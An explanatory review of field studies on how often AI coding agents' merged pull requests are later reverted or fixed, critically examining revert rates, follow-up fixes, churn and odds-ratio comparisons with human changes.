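# Field evidence of accepted machine-generated fixes later reverted or found defective

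## Accepted wrong fixes and the traces they leave

AI coding agents are programs that take a task written in ordinary language, often a bug report, and edit a software project's code to carry it out. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) counts more than 930,000 changes that five of these agents had proposed to projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, by August 2025. Many of those changes were bug fixes, and some wrong fixes were accepted into the projects' main code. A project's version history records later edits, so when somebody notices a wrong fix, the history tends to show that it was undone, corrected or rewritten. Researchers have mostly counted these later edits to study how often people accept machine-written fixes that do not work outside the laboratory.

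These studies count pull requests (PRs), which are proposed sets of changes that a project can review and then merge into its main code or close. In a typical case, a maintainer assigns a bug report to GitHub's agent, Copilot, which writes a patch and opens a PR describing it. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), people give work to Cognition's Devin through Slack or a web page, while developers start OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the Cursor editor's agent from a terminal, an editor or a program.

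Once the PR is open, the project's automated checks build the software, run its tests and often enforce style rules. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. A person may then review the change, comment on it, ask for alterations or approve it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that in a set of 33,596 agent PRs from fairly popular projects, only 24.2% received a formal review, and 39.7% drew any review or comment from an account other than the author's. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 71.5% of the same PRs, and 64% of the bug fixes among them. A merge therefore doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the code, though the developer who launched the agent may have read it before the PR existed, leaving no record.

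Overacceptance means approving machine-generated changes that are wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong changes that reviewers accept. This is easy to calculate in a laboratory. If an experimenter gives reviewers 40 patches that she knows are wrong and they approve 12, the rate is 30%. In a real project, nobody has a complete list of the wrong changes. A field researcher sees only the accepted changes that later caused visible trouble, and misses the wrong changes that reviewers rejected and those that nobody has caught yet. A project that reverts 5% of its merged agent changes therefore does not have an overacceptance rate of 5%.

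### What can happen to a wrong fix

Suppose a web shop's order export crashes whenever a customer has left the phone number blank. An agent writes a four-line fix that makes the export skip any order without a phone number. The crash stops, the existing tests pass, and a reviewer finds the change short and tidy and approves it. But the warehouse works from that export, so a few orders a week now never ship.

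If users complain about an accepted fix, a maintainer will probably revert it, that is, undo it with a new change. The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* advises developers always to consider reverting, because it may be the quickest and least dangerous remedy. Reverts are easy to find, since Git, the usual version-control program, puts the word "Revert" in the message by default. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched for reverts by message and concedes that this misses silent rewrites. A revert also doesn't prove that the change was defective. Corbet (2020), in *Revisiting stable-kernel regressions*, describes a Linux patch that maintainers put into one release, removed from the next after a complaint that it fixed nothing and broke other things, and restored three releases later at somebody's explicit request. He writes that "one doesn't even try" to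 classify such a history.

A developer might instead keep the agent's change and amend it with a follow-up fix, so that the export includes the order and leaves the phone field empty. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for follow-up fixes by finding later bug fixes that touched the same files and then judging, for each pair, whether the later change repaired the earlier one.

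The fault can also disappear without anyone finding it. Three months later, somebody rebuilds the whole export to add a new courier, removing the four lines. Measures of churn and code survival record the removal but not the reason, so a researcher who wants the reason has to sort later changes into repairs and other work. Or the fault lasts until a customer files a bug report the following spring. The history then contains a repair with no stated link to the agent's change. SZZ, a family of algorithms descended from *When do changes induce fixes?*, supplies the link by tracing the repaired lines back to the change that last touched them.

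And perhaps nobody ever notices. The warehouse blames the courier, the customers get refunds, and the change counts as a success in every dataset.

| What happens to the wrong fix | Measure that can catch it | Where the measure goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer undoes it | Revert rate | Misses undoing by hand; includes reverts that have nothing to do with a fault |
| A later change corrects it | Follow-up fix rate | Misses corrections made in other files; can take unrelated fixes for corrections |
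| Somebody rewrites the lines | Churn, code survival, share of corrective maintenance | Lumps faults together with ordinary development unless someone sorts the changes |
| A later bug report leads back to it | SZZ and similar tracing | Misses bugs that nobody reports; can blame the wrong change |
| Nobody notices | None in the version history | Only a fresh examination of the merged change would find it |

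### How often people's accepted fixes are wrong

All of these outcomes also occur with human-written fixes. People wrote wrong fixes, and other people approved them, for decades before agents arrived, so any figure for agents needs to be read alongside that history.

The best-known measurement comes from *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), in which Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over twelve years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected end users. Concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, were the hardest to fix correctly, with 39% of the fixes wrong. Developers who had never touched the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, and the people who wrote and reviewed incorrect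 fixes usually did not know enough about the code. A practitioner's summary, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), adds that almost half of the mistakes could cause crashes, hangs, data corruption or security problems.

Other early figures are near this range or well below it, largely because they count different things. The same summary quotes the software-measurement writer Capers Jones, who put the share of repairs that introduce a new defect at roughly 7%, and above 20% in very complex and badly structured applications. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects. Because that is a share of bugs, it is little evidence of how often fixes fail. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that 29% of 100 randomly chosen fixes on Stack Overflow introduced a new bug, judging by the replies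 under them, though no project had necessarily merged any of those fixes.

Other studies counted bugs that needed more than one fix. *Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs* (An, Khomh and Adams, 2014) replicated one of these studies on five open-source projects. It found that 10.3% to 26.9% of resolved bugs needed more than one fix, compared with 22.5% to 32.8% in the earlier study. An, Khomh and Adams attribute the low end to the WebKit project, where they could not match many commit messages to a bug report. They also explain that the count overstates failure, because developers may deliver a repair in instalments, so a second commit doesn't necessarily mean the first was defective. Reopened bug reports, which made up 5.3% to 13.7% of the total, are also imperfect evidence of a failed fix. Between 33% and 57.5% of the reopened bugs had only one commit attached, mostly because somebody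 had closed the report too early.

Corbet's article is the closest human precedent for the recent work on agents, because he also worked only from traces. Corbet, an editor at LWN, a news site for Linux developers, examined the kernel's "stable" series, which are meant to receive only fixes after release. Linux developers who repair a faulty patch conventionally name it in a "Fixes" tag, so a script can match each repair to the patch it corrects. Among the 14,210 patches in the 4.4 series, Corbet found 834 that repaired or reverted another patch in the same series. In 232 of these cases, the repair arrived in the same release as the fault, so no user can have encountered it. The remaining 602 amount to 4.2% of all patches. But only 36% of the patches had a tag. If the untagged patches include repairs in the same proportion, the rate is 11.8%, and Corbet says the true rate probably lies between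 the two. For the much younger 5.4 series, his bounds were 1.9% and 3.0%.

Corbet doubts that the newer patches were better, because people need time to find faults that are already there. In 2016 he found 39 repairs of faults in version 4.4.14. Less than four years later, the same search, limited to faults introduced by that version or earlier, turned up 110. Studies of agents have the same problem. A researcher who watches a merged change for 30 or 90 days will see only a fraction of its eventual repairs, and nobody knows in advance how large that fraction is.

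Reported rates of bad human fixes range from about 2% to nearly 30%, depending on what counts as a bad fix, how researchers look for it and how long they wait. No single human rate can therefore serve as a baseline for agents. A 30-day count of follow-up fixes that falls below Yin and colleagues' 15% to 24% would not show that agents do better than people. Agents can be compared fairly only with human changes from the same repositories and months, with bad fixes found in the same way.

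### The AIDev dataset

Many of the field studies take their agent PRs from one dataset, AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan, of Queen's University in Canada, released it in July 2025 with *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* and have since enlarged it. The full set now holds 932,791 agent PRs from 116,211 repositories. For most of them, it gives little more than the title, description, dates and outcome. It includes reviews, comments and code changes only for a curated set, the 33,596 PRs already mentioned, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity).

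GitHub has no field that marks a PR as machine-written, so the team searched for signs that each agent leaves behind.

| Agent | Sign that identifies its PRs | Start date in the first release | PRs in the curated set | Of these, bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch name begins with "codex/" | 16 May 2025 | 21,799 | 4,338 |
| Copilot | Branch name begins with "copilot/", plus a check of the account | 1 January 2025 | 4,970 | 1,993 |
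| Devin | Its own bot account is the author | 24 December 2024 | 4,827 | 1,249 |
| Cursor | Branch name begins with "cursor/" | 1 January 2025 | 1,541 | 411 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 | 459 | 115 |

These signs are probably good evidence that an agent took part, but their absence is poor evidence that none did. If a developer uses Claude Code and deletes the co-author line, the PR is not counted as an agent's. It may even be counted as human, because the team drew its human comparison group (about 6,600 PRs from the first half of 2025) from PRs in popular repositories that it had not attributed to an agent. Any such mixing would make agents and people look more alike than they are. A PR labeled as an agent's may also contain human work, because people can add their own commits before it merges.

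Codex accounts for 65% of the PRs in the curated set. Its share rises to three quarters among merged PRs because projects merged 82.6% of Codex's PRs but only 43.0% of Copilot's. A pooled figure for "agents" therefore mostly describes one product in its first eleven weeks. Codex also has the smallest share of PRs with review records. Kraishan found them for 5.4% of Codex PRs, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

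*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 8,106 fixes in the set, or 24%, and 14,450 new features, using labels assigned by a language model. The popular subset, AIDev-pop, has had two definitions, requiring 500 stars in the first release and 100 later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues use the 500-star threshold, while most others use the 100-star one.

The last PR in the curated set dates from 30 July 2025, so every agent in it ran on models available by then. Researchers still use the set because nothing else is comparable in size. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) draws on the same 33,596 PRs. Kraishan warns that his conclusions may not transfer to later versions of the agents. The same caution applies to any result from this set, since newer agents may make fewer mistakes, or may take on harder work and make more.

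### Reading an odds ratio

Most comparisons between agents and people are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. Say a project reverts 10 of 100 merged agent changes and 5 of 100 merged human ones. The odds of a revert are 10/90, or 0.111, for the agents and 5/95, or 0.053, for the people, so the odds ratio is 0.111/0.053, or about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the project reverts agent changes less often than human ones.

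In this example the plain ratio of the two percentages is 2, close to the odds ratio, as it always is when the event is rare. With common events the two drift apart. If the project reverted 50% and 25%, the percentages would still stand at two to one, but the odds ratio would be 3. (Studies that follow code through time often use a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which something happens from moment to moment.)

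Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 74 of 2,012 merged agent PRs (3.68%) drew a confirmed follow-up fix within 30 days, against 95 of 4,063 human PRs (2.34%). The odds ratio from these totals is 1.59 (74/1,938 divided by 95/3,968). They report 1.62 because they compared agents with people inside each of the 218 repositories that had both, then combined the results. This adjustment matters even though the number barely changes, because the ratio from the totals would be too high if agents worked mainly in projects where everyone's code needs a lot of repair. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the data fit a small excess of fixes on agent changes about as well as they fit a doubling.

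## How often merged agent changes are reverted

Two studies from 2026 report revert rates of 0.8% and 11.5% for changes outside the agent group. Most of that gap is probably because the researchers counted different things as reverts. Neither study gives a separate rate for bug fixes, so the figures also cover new features, tests and clean-up work.

### Three reverts in dotnet/runtime

The lower figure comes from Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), by Stephen Toub, an engineer on the .NET team. The roughly 14-million-line dotnet/runtime repository holds the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for running programs written in C# and related languages. Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, GitHub's Copilot agent opened 878 PRs there. Maintainers merged 535 and later reverted three of those (0.6%). They reverted 33 (0.8%) of the 4,251 other PRs merged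 in the same period.

Three reverts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 in 535 runs from 0.12% to 1.63%. The odds ratio against the other PRs is 0.72, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.4, so maintainers may revert the agent's changes twice as often as everyone else's, or only a quarter as often. With two more reverts, the agent's revert rate would have been higher than that of the other PRs. Microsoft accepts that the difference is not statistically meaningful and claims only that the data show "no red flags". An 80% chance of detecting a true doubling would require around 2,000 merged agent PRs. Six other .NET repositories that Toub describes merged another 1,350, so counting reverts there too would bring the sample close to that size.

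Automated accounts, such as those that update dependencies, opened 666 of the 4,251 PRs in the comparison group. If maintainers reverted none of those, the revert rate for human PRs was 0.92%. Toub adds, based on conversations with teammates, that most PRs now involve significant AI help. So the comparison is largely between an agent working unattended and people writing code with AI help.

The agent's changes may also have had less time to go wrong. Maintainers requested 518 of the 878 agent PRs (59%) in the last twelve weeks of the period. Microsoft doesn't track each change for a fixed length of time, so a change merged in March had at most three weeks to cause trouble before the count. In Corbet's experience, old Linux releases kept needing new repairs for years, which suggests that the count of three will grow.

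These PRs also came from an unusually careful process. The agent can't open a PR in the repository unless someone with maintainer rights requests it. Seventy engineers made requests, but ten of them made about 58% of the total, and Toub and one colleague made about 28%. The same two people wrote 36% of the human comments on the agent's PRs. Merged agent PRs received a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for merged human PRs. An AI reviewer also examined every PR. Twelve merged agent PRs received no comments, though according to Microsoft a person approved each one.

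In 280 of the 535 merged agent PRs (52%), a person had added commits to the agent's branch. Someone other than the author had added commits to 10% of human PRs. The 0.6% revert rate therefore reflects the joint work of the agent and experienced maintainers. Another 253 agent PRs were closed without merging, but 112 of those were drafts that expired before anyone reviewed them.

Task choice probably lowered the revert rate further. Maintainers gave the agent bounded tasks and mostly kept it away from native code, the lower-level C++ parts of the runtime, where it made mistakes more often. Test files made up 65.7% of the lines it added in merged PRs, compared with 49.9% in a sample of human PRs. A bad test can mislead developers, but it doesn't crash a customer's program, so developers are under less pressure to revert it. Microsoft warns that the agent and the people did such different work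 that the data can at best indicate the direction of a difference.

The search found only merged PRs with "revert" in the title that referred to another PR by number or title. It would miss a faulty change that a maintainer removed as part of a larger PR, or in one titled "Restore old buffer check". Toub acknowledges that the search slightly undercounts reverts. If it missed the same proportion in both groups, the comparison would still be valid, though both rates would be too low.

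### Ninety days of reverts on AIDev

Kraishan counted reverts on a much larger scale, following 26,283 merged PRs for 90 days each. These PRs came from the agent PRs in the curated AIDev set and a sample of human ones. The table's count of human PRs is that total minus the five agents' PRs.

| Who opened the PR | Merged PRs followed | Revert rate within 90 days | Odds ratio against humans (95% interval) |
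|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% | 1 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

Only Codex and Devin differ clearly from the human rate, with Codex below it and Devin above. Pooling the agents would hide this. The combined rate for all five is about 7.7%, compared with 11.5% for humans, but Codex accounts for three quarters of the agent PRs. Without Codex, the combined rate is about 13%. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

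That conclusion depends on how he identified a revert. For each merged PR, he took the file that the PR had changed most and retrieved every commit that touched it in the next 90 days. He flagged the PR if any of those commits had a revert-style message. He does not describe checking whether the commit undid that particular PR.

A PR can count as reverted even though its change is still in place and working. For example, an agent's PR adds one setting to a project's central configuration file, and five weeks later a developer undoes an unrelated library upgrade because it slowed the site down. The upgrade had changed the same file, so the agent's PR counts as reverted, as does every other PR that had the same most-changed file and merged in the 90 days before the revert.

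A hypothetical example illustrates how large this error could be. Suppose that 1% of all commits in a project are reverts, scattered at random, and that 12 commits touch a given file in the 90 days after a merge. The chance that at least one of the 12 is a revert is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%. That is almost exactly the human rate in the table, even though nobody in this example has reverted the PR itself.

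Most files get fewer later commits than that. The median human PR changed 52 lines and had 5.3 later commits per 100 changed lines, which suggests about three later commits on a typical file. With three commits, the same calculation gives 3%. But a few busy files can get dozens of commits, so accidental matches could make up a large part of the 11.5%. Estimating how large would require reading some of the roughly 2,100 flagged cases.

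### Why the two baselines differ fifteenfold

In dotnet/runtime, a PR counted as reverted only if a later PR named it. In AIDev, a PR counted as reverted if a commit with a revert-style message touched the same file. The first rule misses real reverts and the second adds false ones, which widens the gap between the baselines.

A platform that millions of developers depend on may also have a lower revert rate than the 810 popular repositories from which Kraishan drew his human sample, because its maintainers test and review more before merging. But that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who also studied AIDev, confirmed a follow-up fix within 30 days for only 2.34% of human PRs. Their window was shorter and their repositories were more popular, but outright reverts are still unlikely to be five times as common as confirmed fixes. Corbet's higher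 estimate for Linux, 11.8%, covers both reverts and fixes over several years. An 11.5% rate for reverts alone within 90 days therefore looks far too high.

If the human rate is inflated, the comparison between agents and people might still hold, provided that false matches were equally common on both sides, but they would push every odds ratio towards 1. Suppose that projects truly revert 2% of one agent's changes and 1% of human ones, and that false matches add about 10 percentage points to each. The recorded rates would be 12% and 11%, so a doubling would look like a trivial difference. If so, the similar results for Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and humans are weak evidence that the agents' changes are as sound as human ones.

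There is less reason to assume that false matches affected Codex and humans equally, because at least 58% of the merged agent PRs in Kraishan's revert comparison came from repositories with no human PR in the sample. He took all his human PRs from 810 repositories that also had agent PRs, but those repositories contained only 9,750 agent PRs, merged or not, and the comparison includes 23,248 merged ones. He did not adjust the odds ratios for repository.

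The files Codex changed received slightly more later commits than the files humans changed, so busier files can't explain the gap between the two. A smaller share of the commits to Codex's files had revert messages. Codex's changes may have been better, or many of its PRs may have come from developers who seldom revert anything and instead ask the agent for another change when something breaks. A comparison with human PRs from the same repositories would help separate these explanations. Until someone makes it, the claim that projects revert Codex's work half as often as people's is unproven, as is the claim that they revert Devin's more often.

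### The churn result in the same study

Kraishan also used the same later commits to measure churn, which he defined as the number of commits that touched the PR's most-changed file within 90 days, per 100 lines changed in the PR. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5, compared with 5.3 for humans. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, while Codex and Devin were close to it. He concludes that none of the five agents creates a measurably higher maintenance burden per line than human contributors.

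Claude Code's apparent advantage comes almost entirely from the size of its PRs. Its median PR changed 495 lines, while the median human PR changed 52. If the main file in each PR gets three later commits, the rate is 5.8 commits per 100 changed lines for the human PR and 0.6 for the Claude Code PR, nearly the same as the published medians. Without the division by size, Claude Code's files had only negligibly fewer later commits than human ones. Copilot's result is more robust, since its files had the fewest later commits even before the division.

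The churn measure counts later commits to one of the PR's files, whichever lines they change, and divides by the size of the whole PR. For a 495-line PR spread over ten files, it divides by all 495 lines but counts commits to only one file. Dividing by size would make sense if the measure counted how many of the PR's own lines somebody later changed. The commits may also be ordinary development. So the churn result doesn't fix the problems with the revert result, and it isn't separate evidence that the merged changes were sound.

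### A company that doubled its output

Public repositories do not clearly show what happens when nearly everybody in an organisation starts using AI at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such organisation, a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged PRs per person within a year. The company gave the researchers its PR history and tool logs for 802 developers and 196,212 PRs, from January 2024 to April 2026.

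The developers roughly met the target. Monthly PRs per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of PRs as AI-written. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of PRs, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review spread from about 19% of PRs to about 84%.

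Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's PRs by the end. If people had been catching many wrong changes, one would expect that share to rise as they paid less attention. He and colleagues also compared each developer's months before and after adopting AI, allowing for organisation-wide changes after the mandate. The revert share was 0.4 percentage points lower after adoption, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

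Their "revert rate" differs from both earlier ones because it is the share of PRs that are themselves reverts, rather than the share of merged PRs that were later reverted. The distinction matters little for the whole company, because more bad merges should lead to more reverts, whoever writes the reverts. AI was writing nearly everything by the end, so the flat company-wide share is reasonable evidence against a large rise in reverts per merged change.

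A developer's revert share counts the reverts that developer makes. If Maria merges a faulty AI-written change and Tom undoes it, the revert appears in Tom's record and Maria's revert share doesn't rise. The estimate for developers who took up AI is therefore a poor measure of how often colleagues had to undo their work.

The study also found that PRs with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the mandate. This means that PRs that undid earlier changes tended to lack the AI label, perhaps because undoing a change on GitHub takes only a click and no AI help. It doesn't mean that people reverted AI-written changes less often.

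The absolute numbers are less reassuring than the shares. Using their model, He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, total PRs per developer were 1.8 times what they would otherwise have been, revert PRs 1.4 times and bug-fix PRs 2.6 times. Developers may have been working through old bugs, since AI makes small repairs easier. They may also have been fixing new AI-written code with more AI-written changes instead of reverting it. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell old bugs from new ones. They also note that AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which may make bug fixes easier to identify by searching titles.

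They tested whether bug fixes were more likely to follow AI-written PRs. In the seven days after an AI-written PR was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other PRs. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the developer was busier, not that the change was worse. After adjustment, the difference between the two increases was 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The test is imprecise because authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of 45.5% of all merged PRs, and the data don't show which earlier change, if any, each fix addressed.

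He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out harm that appears more slowly. The company may have applied the AI label to safer changes, and neither reverts nor quick fixes reveal defects that surface months later. The company also offered favourable conditions for AI, with no limit on tool budgets and many new repositories, so firms with older code might see different results.

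### When trouble comes later

How long a study waits before checking for reverts probably affects the rate it finds as much as how it searches for them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked for reverts and other later changes 7, 30 and 90 days after a commit. They identified 12,749 commits containing AI-written code from developers' comments acknowledging it, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and compared them with earlier human commits from the same repositories.

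After seven days, the AI-involved code differed little from the comparison group. After 30 and 90 days, it had been edited more often and by more people, and it took longer to stabilise. It was also slightly more likely to receive a fixing commit. Mao and colleagues identified these commits by words such as "fix" and "revert", so this result combines reverts with repairs, and they draw no conclusion about reverts alone. They take the low averages as a sign that a minority of commits caused most of the extra work.

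Their sample differs from agent PRs. Most of the code came from general-purpose chatbots, and developers had usually pasted it in and adapted it. Developers may also label a function as ChatGPT's work because they trust it less and expect to return to it. The human commits all predate the repository's first known use of AI, so the two groups come from different stages of each project. Even so, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about checks that stop after a week or two, such as the search for follow-up fixes at the software company. The same caution applies to Toub's count of reverts in dotnet/runtime, where many of the agent's changes were only weeks old at the time.

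### What a revert records

Maintainers revert a change when they judge that removing it is better than keeping it, which may have little to do with whether the change was right. Sometimes the change breaks the build on a system that the automated checks did not cover. For most of the ten months in dotnet/runtime, Copilot's agent could run only on Linux, so it could write code for Windows but not compile it. The team's automated checks cover many more systems, but Microsoft mentions a recent problem that appeared only when a program used tens of gigabytes of memory. When the main branch stops building, a maintainer may revert first and look for the cause afterwards, even if the change needs only one more line.

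A team may also revert a sound feature because it will miss the release or a partner's system isn't ready, then merge it again a month later. A count of reverts doesn't distinguish any of these cases from reverts that followed a real defect. Telling them apart requires reading the discussion around each revert. Toub reports only a count of three reverts, and Kraishan reports only a percentage. Neither figure gives the share of reverts that exposed a mistake the reviewer should have caught.

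Revert counts also leave out many accepted mistakes. A clean revert is easiest in the first hours or days. Once other people have built on a change, removing it may break their work, so it is simpler to fix the fault in place. Coding agents probably make developers even more likely to fix a fault than revert the change, because an agent can produce a correction within minutes. If so, revert rates could fall as agents spread, even if the code that reviewers accept gets no better. In the company's figures, bug fixes grew much faster than reverts, which is consistent with this.

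Some faults give developers no reason to revert. Toub reports that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat an existing bug as correct behaviour. Such a test passes until somebody fixes the bug, and its failure then makes the fix look wrong. The developer will most likely edit the test rather than revert the PR that added it. Security weaknesses can stay hidden even longer. Kraishan searched the added lines for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 9.5% of Claude Code's PRs, about twice the human rate. These patterns are only warning signs, and Claude Code's PRs were much larger than the human ones, but its revert rate did not reflect the difference in risky patterns.

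One accepted bug fix in dotnet/runtime was incomplete but was not reverted. A member of the team reported that a function for decoding Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, wrongly rejected some input. If the text contained spaces and little memory was reserved for the result, the function returned an error indicating that the result would not fit. Toub assigned the report to Copilot a few minutes later. The agent added the missing condition and some tests, then wrote more tests at the reviewers' request, and the team merged the PR. The colleague who had reported the bug then found that other variations of it remained. He reopened the report and opened a second PR that handled the remaining cases without changing the agent's lines. Microsoft describes the first fix as correct but too narrow. The revert count includes it among the 532 merged agent PRs that were not reverted.

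## Follow-up fixes to merged agent pull requests

The second Base64 PR in dotnet/runtime is a follow-up fix, and counts of reverts leave out such fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later PRs that repaired any of 6,774 merged agent PRs and 5,044 merged human PRs from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. The agent PRs include new features and documentation as well as bug fixes, and the rates below cover them all together, with no separate rate for bug fixes.

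### Finding candidate fixes

A later PR counted as a candidate fix if it passed four filters:

1. It merged into the same repository after the original PR, within 30 days.
2. AIDev labels it as a bug fix.
3. It changed at least one file that the original PR had also changed.
4. At least one of those shared files was not boilerplate, such as a changelog or a generated file, because nearly every PR changes files like these.

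The later PR could come from a person or an agent. The researchers dropped any PR that merged too late for a full 30 days of observation, which left 4,505 agent PRs. Of these, 1,032 (22.9%) had at least one candidate fix.

The second filter depends on an automated label. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-4.1-mini assigned AIDev's labels, and that several PRs labelled as test changes touched no file the study recognised as a test. Reverts have a separate label, and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* shows that only 16 of the 33,596 agent PRs in the curated set have that label. A PR labelled as a revert can't be a candidate fix, so the follow-up rate excludes any revert that the model labelled correctly.

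### From candidate to verified fix

As in Kraishan's search for reverts, a later change to the same file may have nothing to do with the agent's work. To remove such cases, two of the researchers each read the same 50 pairs of agent PRs and candidate fixes, including the titles, descriptions, commit messages and changes to the shared files. They called the later PR a direct fix only if it repaired a defect, or wrong or incomplete behaviour, that the original PR had introduced or left behind. A later PR that only extended or tidied the same code didn't count. They agreed on 45 of the 50 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. It fell to 0.60 when they also had to separate related work from unrelated work, so the study uses only the label for whether the later PR was a direct fix.

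Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, then labelled the remaining 2,510 agent pairs and 2,206 human pairs from the same information. One of the researchers checked its labels on 50 new pairs from each group, and the kappa between the two on the agent pairs was 0.78. In each group, the researcher agreed with 27 of the model's 30 direct-fix labels. The model's estimated precision is therefore 90%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 95%.

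This left 203 of the 4,505 agent PRs (4.5%) with a verified fix. The two researchers had confirmed 14 of these fixes by hand. If 90% of the other 189 are real, the total is about 184, or 4.1% of the agent PRs.

| Who opened the merged PR | PRs with 30 full days | Candidate fix | Verified fix | Adjusted for the model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,049 | 24.8% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Cursor | 153 | 15.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
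| Devin | 1,519 | 21.5% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Copilot | 721 | 23.4% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Claude Code | 63 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| All five agents | 4,505 | 22.9% | 4.5% | 4.1% |

Codex has the highest rate of verified fixes here, although it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data. The two studies used different repositories and methods, but the contrast fits the earlier suggestion that Codex users tend to ask for another change instead of undoing the last one.

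Four out of five PRs with a candidate fix had no verified fix, so a researcher who stopped after the four filters would have reported a rate five times as high. Several studies do stop there or earlier. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that files changed without matching documentation were 8.6% to 11.7% more likely, in relative terms, to get a later fix. If most of those fixes are unrelated to the original change, a difference that small could just mean that the undocumented files were edited more often. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) uses a looser measure, the time until a later PR modifies a newly added file for any reason.

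The true rate under the 30-day, same-file rule could be well above 4.1%, because that figure corrects for pairs the model wrongly accepted but not for those it wrongly rejected. The model rejected roughly 2,260 agent pairs. If one in twenty of these was a real fix, it missed about 113, compared with 263 verified pairs. There are more pairs than PRs because some PRs needed several fixes.

### The comparison with human PRs

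AIDev's human PRs end on 28 June 2025. To compare the groups fairly, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cut both off at that date and kept only PRs merged at least 30 days earlier. The resulting rates, given in the first section, were 3.68% for agent PRs (74 with a verified fix) and 2.34% for human PRs, with a crude odds ratio of 1.59. The difference is about one extra fix for every 75 merged PRs.

A crude odds ratio can mislead when it pools projects with different fix rates. Suppose one project fixes 10% of its merged PRs within a month and has 200 agent PRs and 50 human ones, while another fixes 2% and has 50 agent PRs and 200 human ones. Within each project, agent and human PRs are fixed at the same rate. But combining the projects gives 21 fixed PRs out of 250 for agents and 9 out of 250 for humans, an odds ratio of about 2.5.

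The researchers avoided this with the Mantel–Haenszel method. For each repository, it multiplies the number of fixed agent PRs by the number of unfixed human PRs and divides the product by the repository's total PRs. It then does the same with unfixed agent PRs and fixed human PRs. The odds ratio is the sum of the first results across all repositories divided by the sum of the second. In the example, both sums are 4.384, so the ratio is exactly 1.

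On the real data, the method gives the ratio of 1.62 already mentioned (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39), so differences between repositories don't explain the excess. But repositories with no verified fixes add nothing to either sum, so the estimate depends on the minority that had some.

The early cut-off also limits which agents the comparison covers. AIDev's Codex PRs start on 16 May 2025, and a PR had to merge by about 29 May to qualify, so only Codex's first two weeks are included. Cursor had four qualifying PRs. Claude Code had at most two with a verified fix, and Copilot had none. Devin and Codex must therefore account for at least 68 of the 74 fixed PRs, and the 1.62 figure provides almost no evidence about Cursor, Claude Code or Copilot.

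A bigger problem is that the researchers looked for fixes only among PRs already in their two groups. The agent group contains the merged PRs that AIDev's search could attribute to an agent, but the human group is clearly a small sample. It has 5,044 PRs from hundreds of repositories over six months, whereas dotnet/runtime alone merged 4,251 non-agent PRs in ten months. If a person repaired a merged change in a PR outside the sample, the repair wasn't counted.

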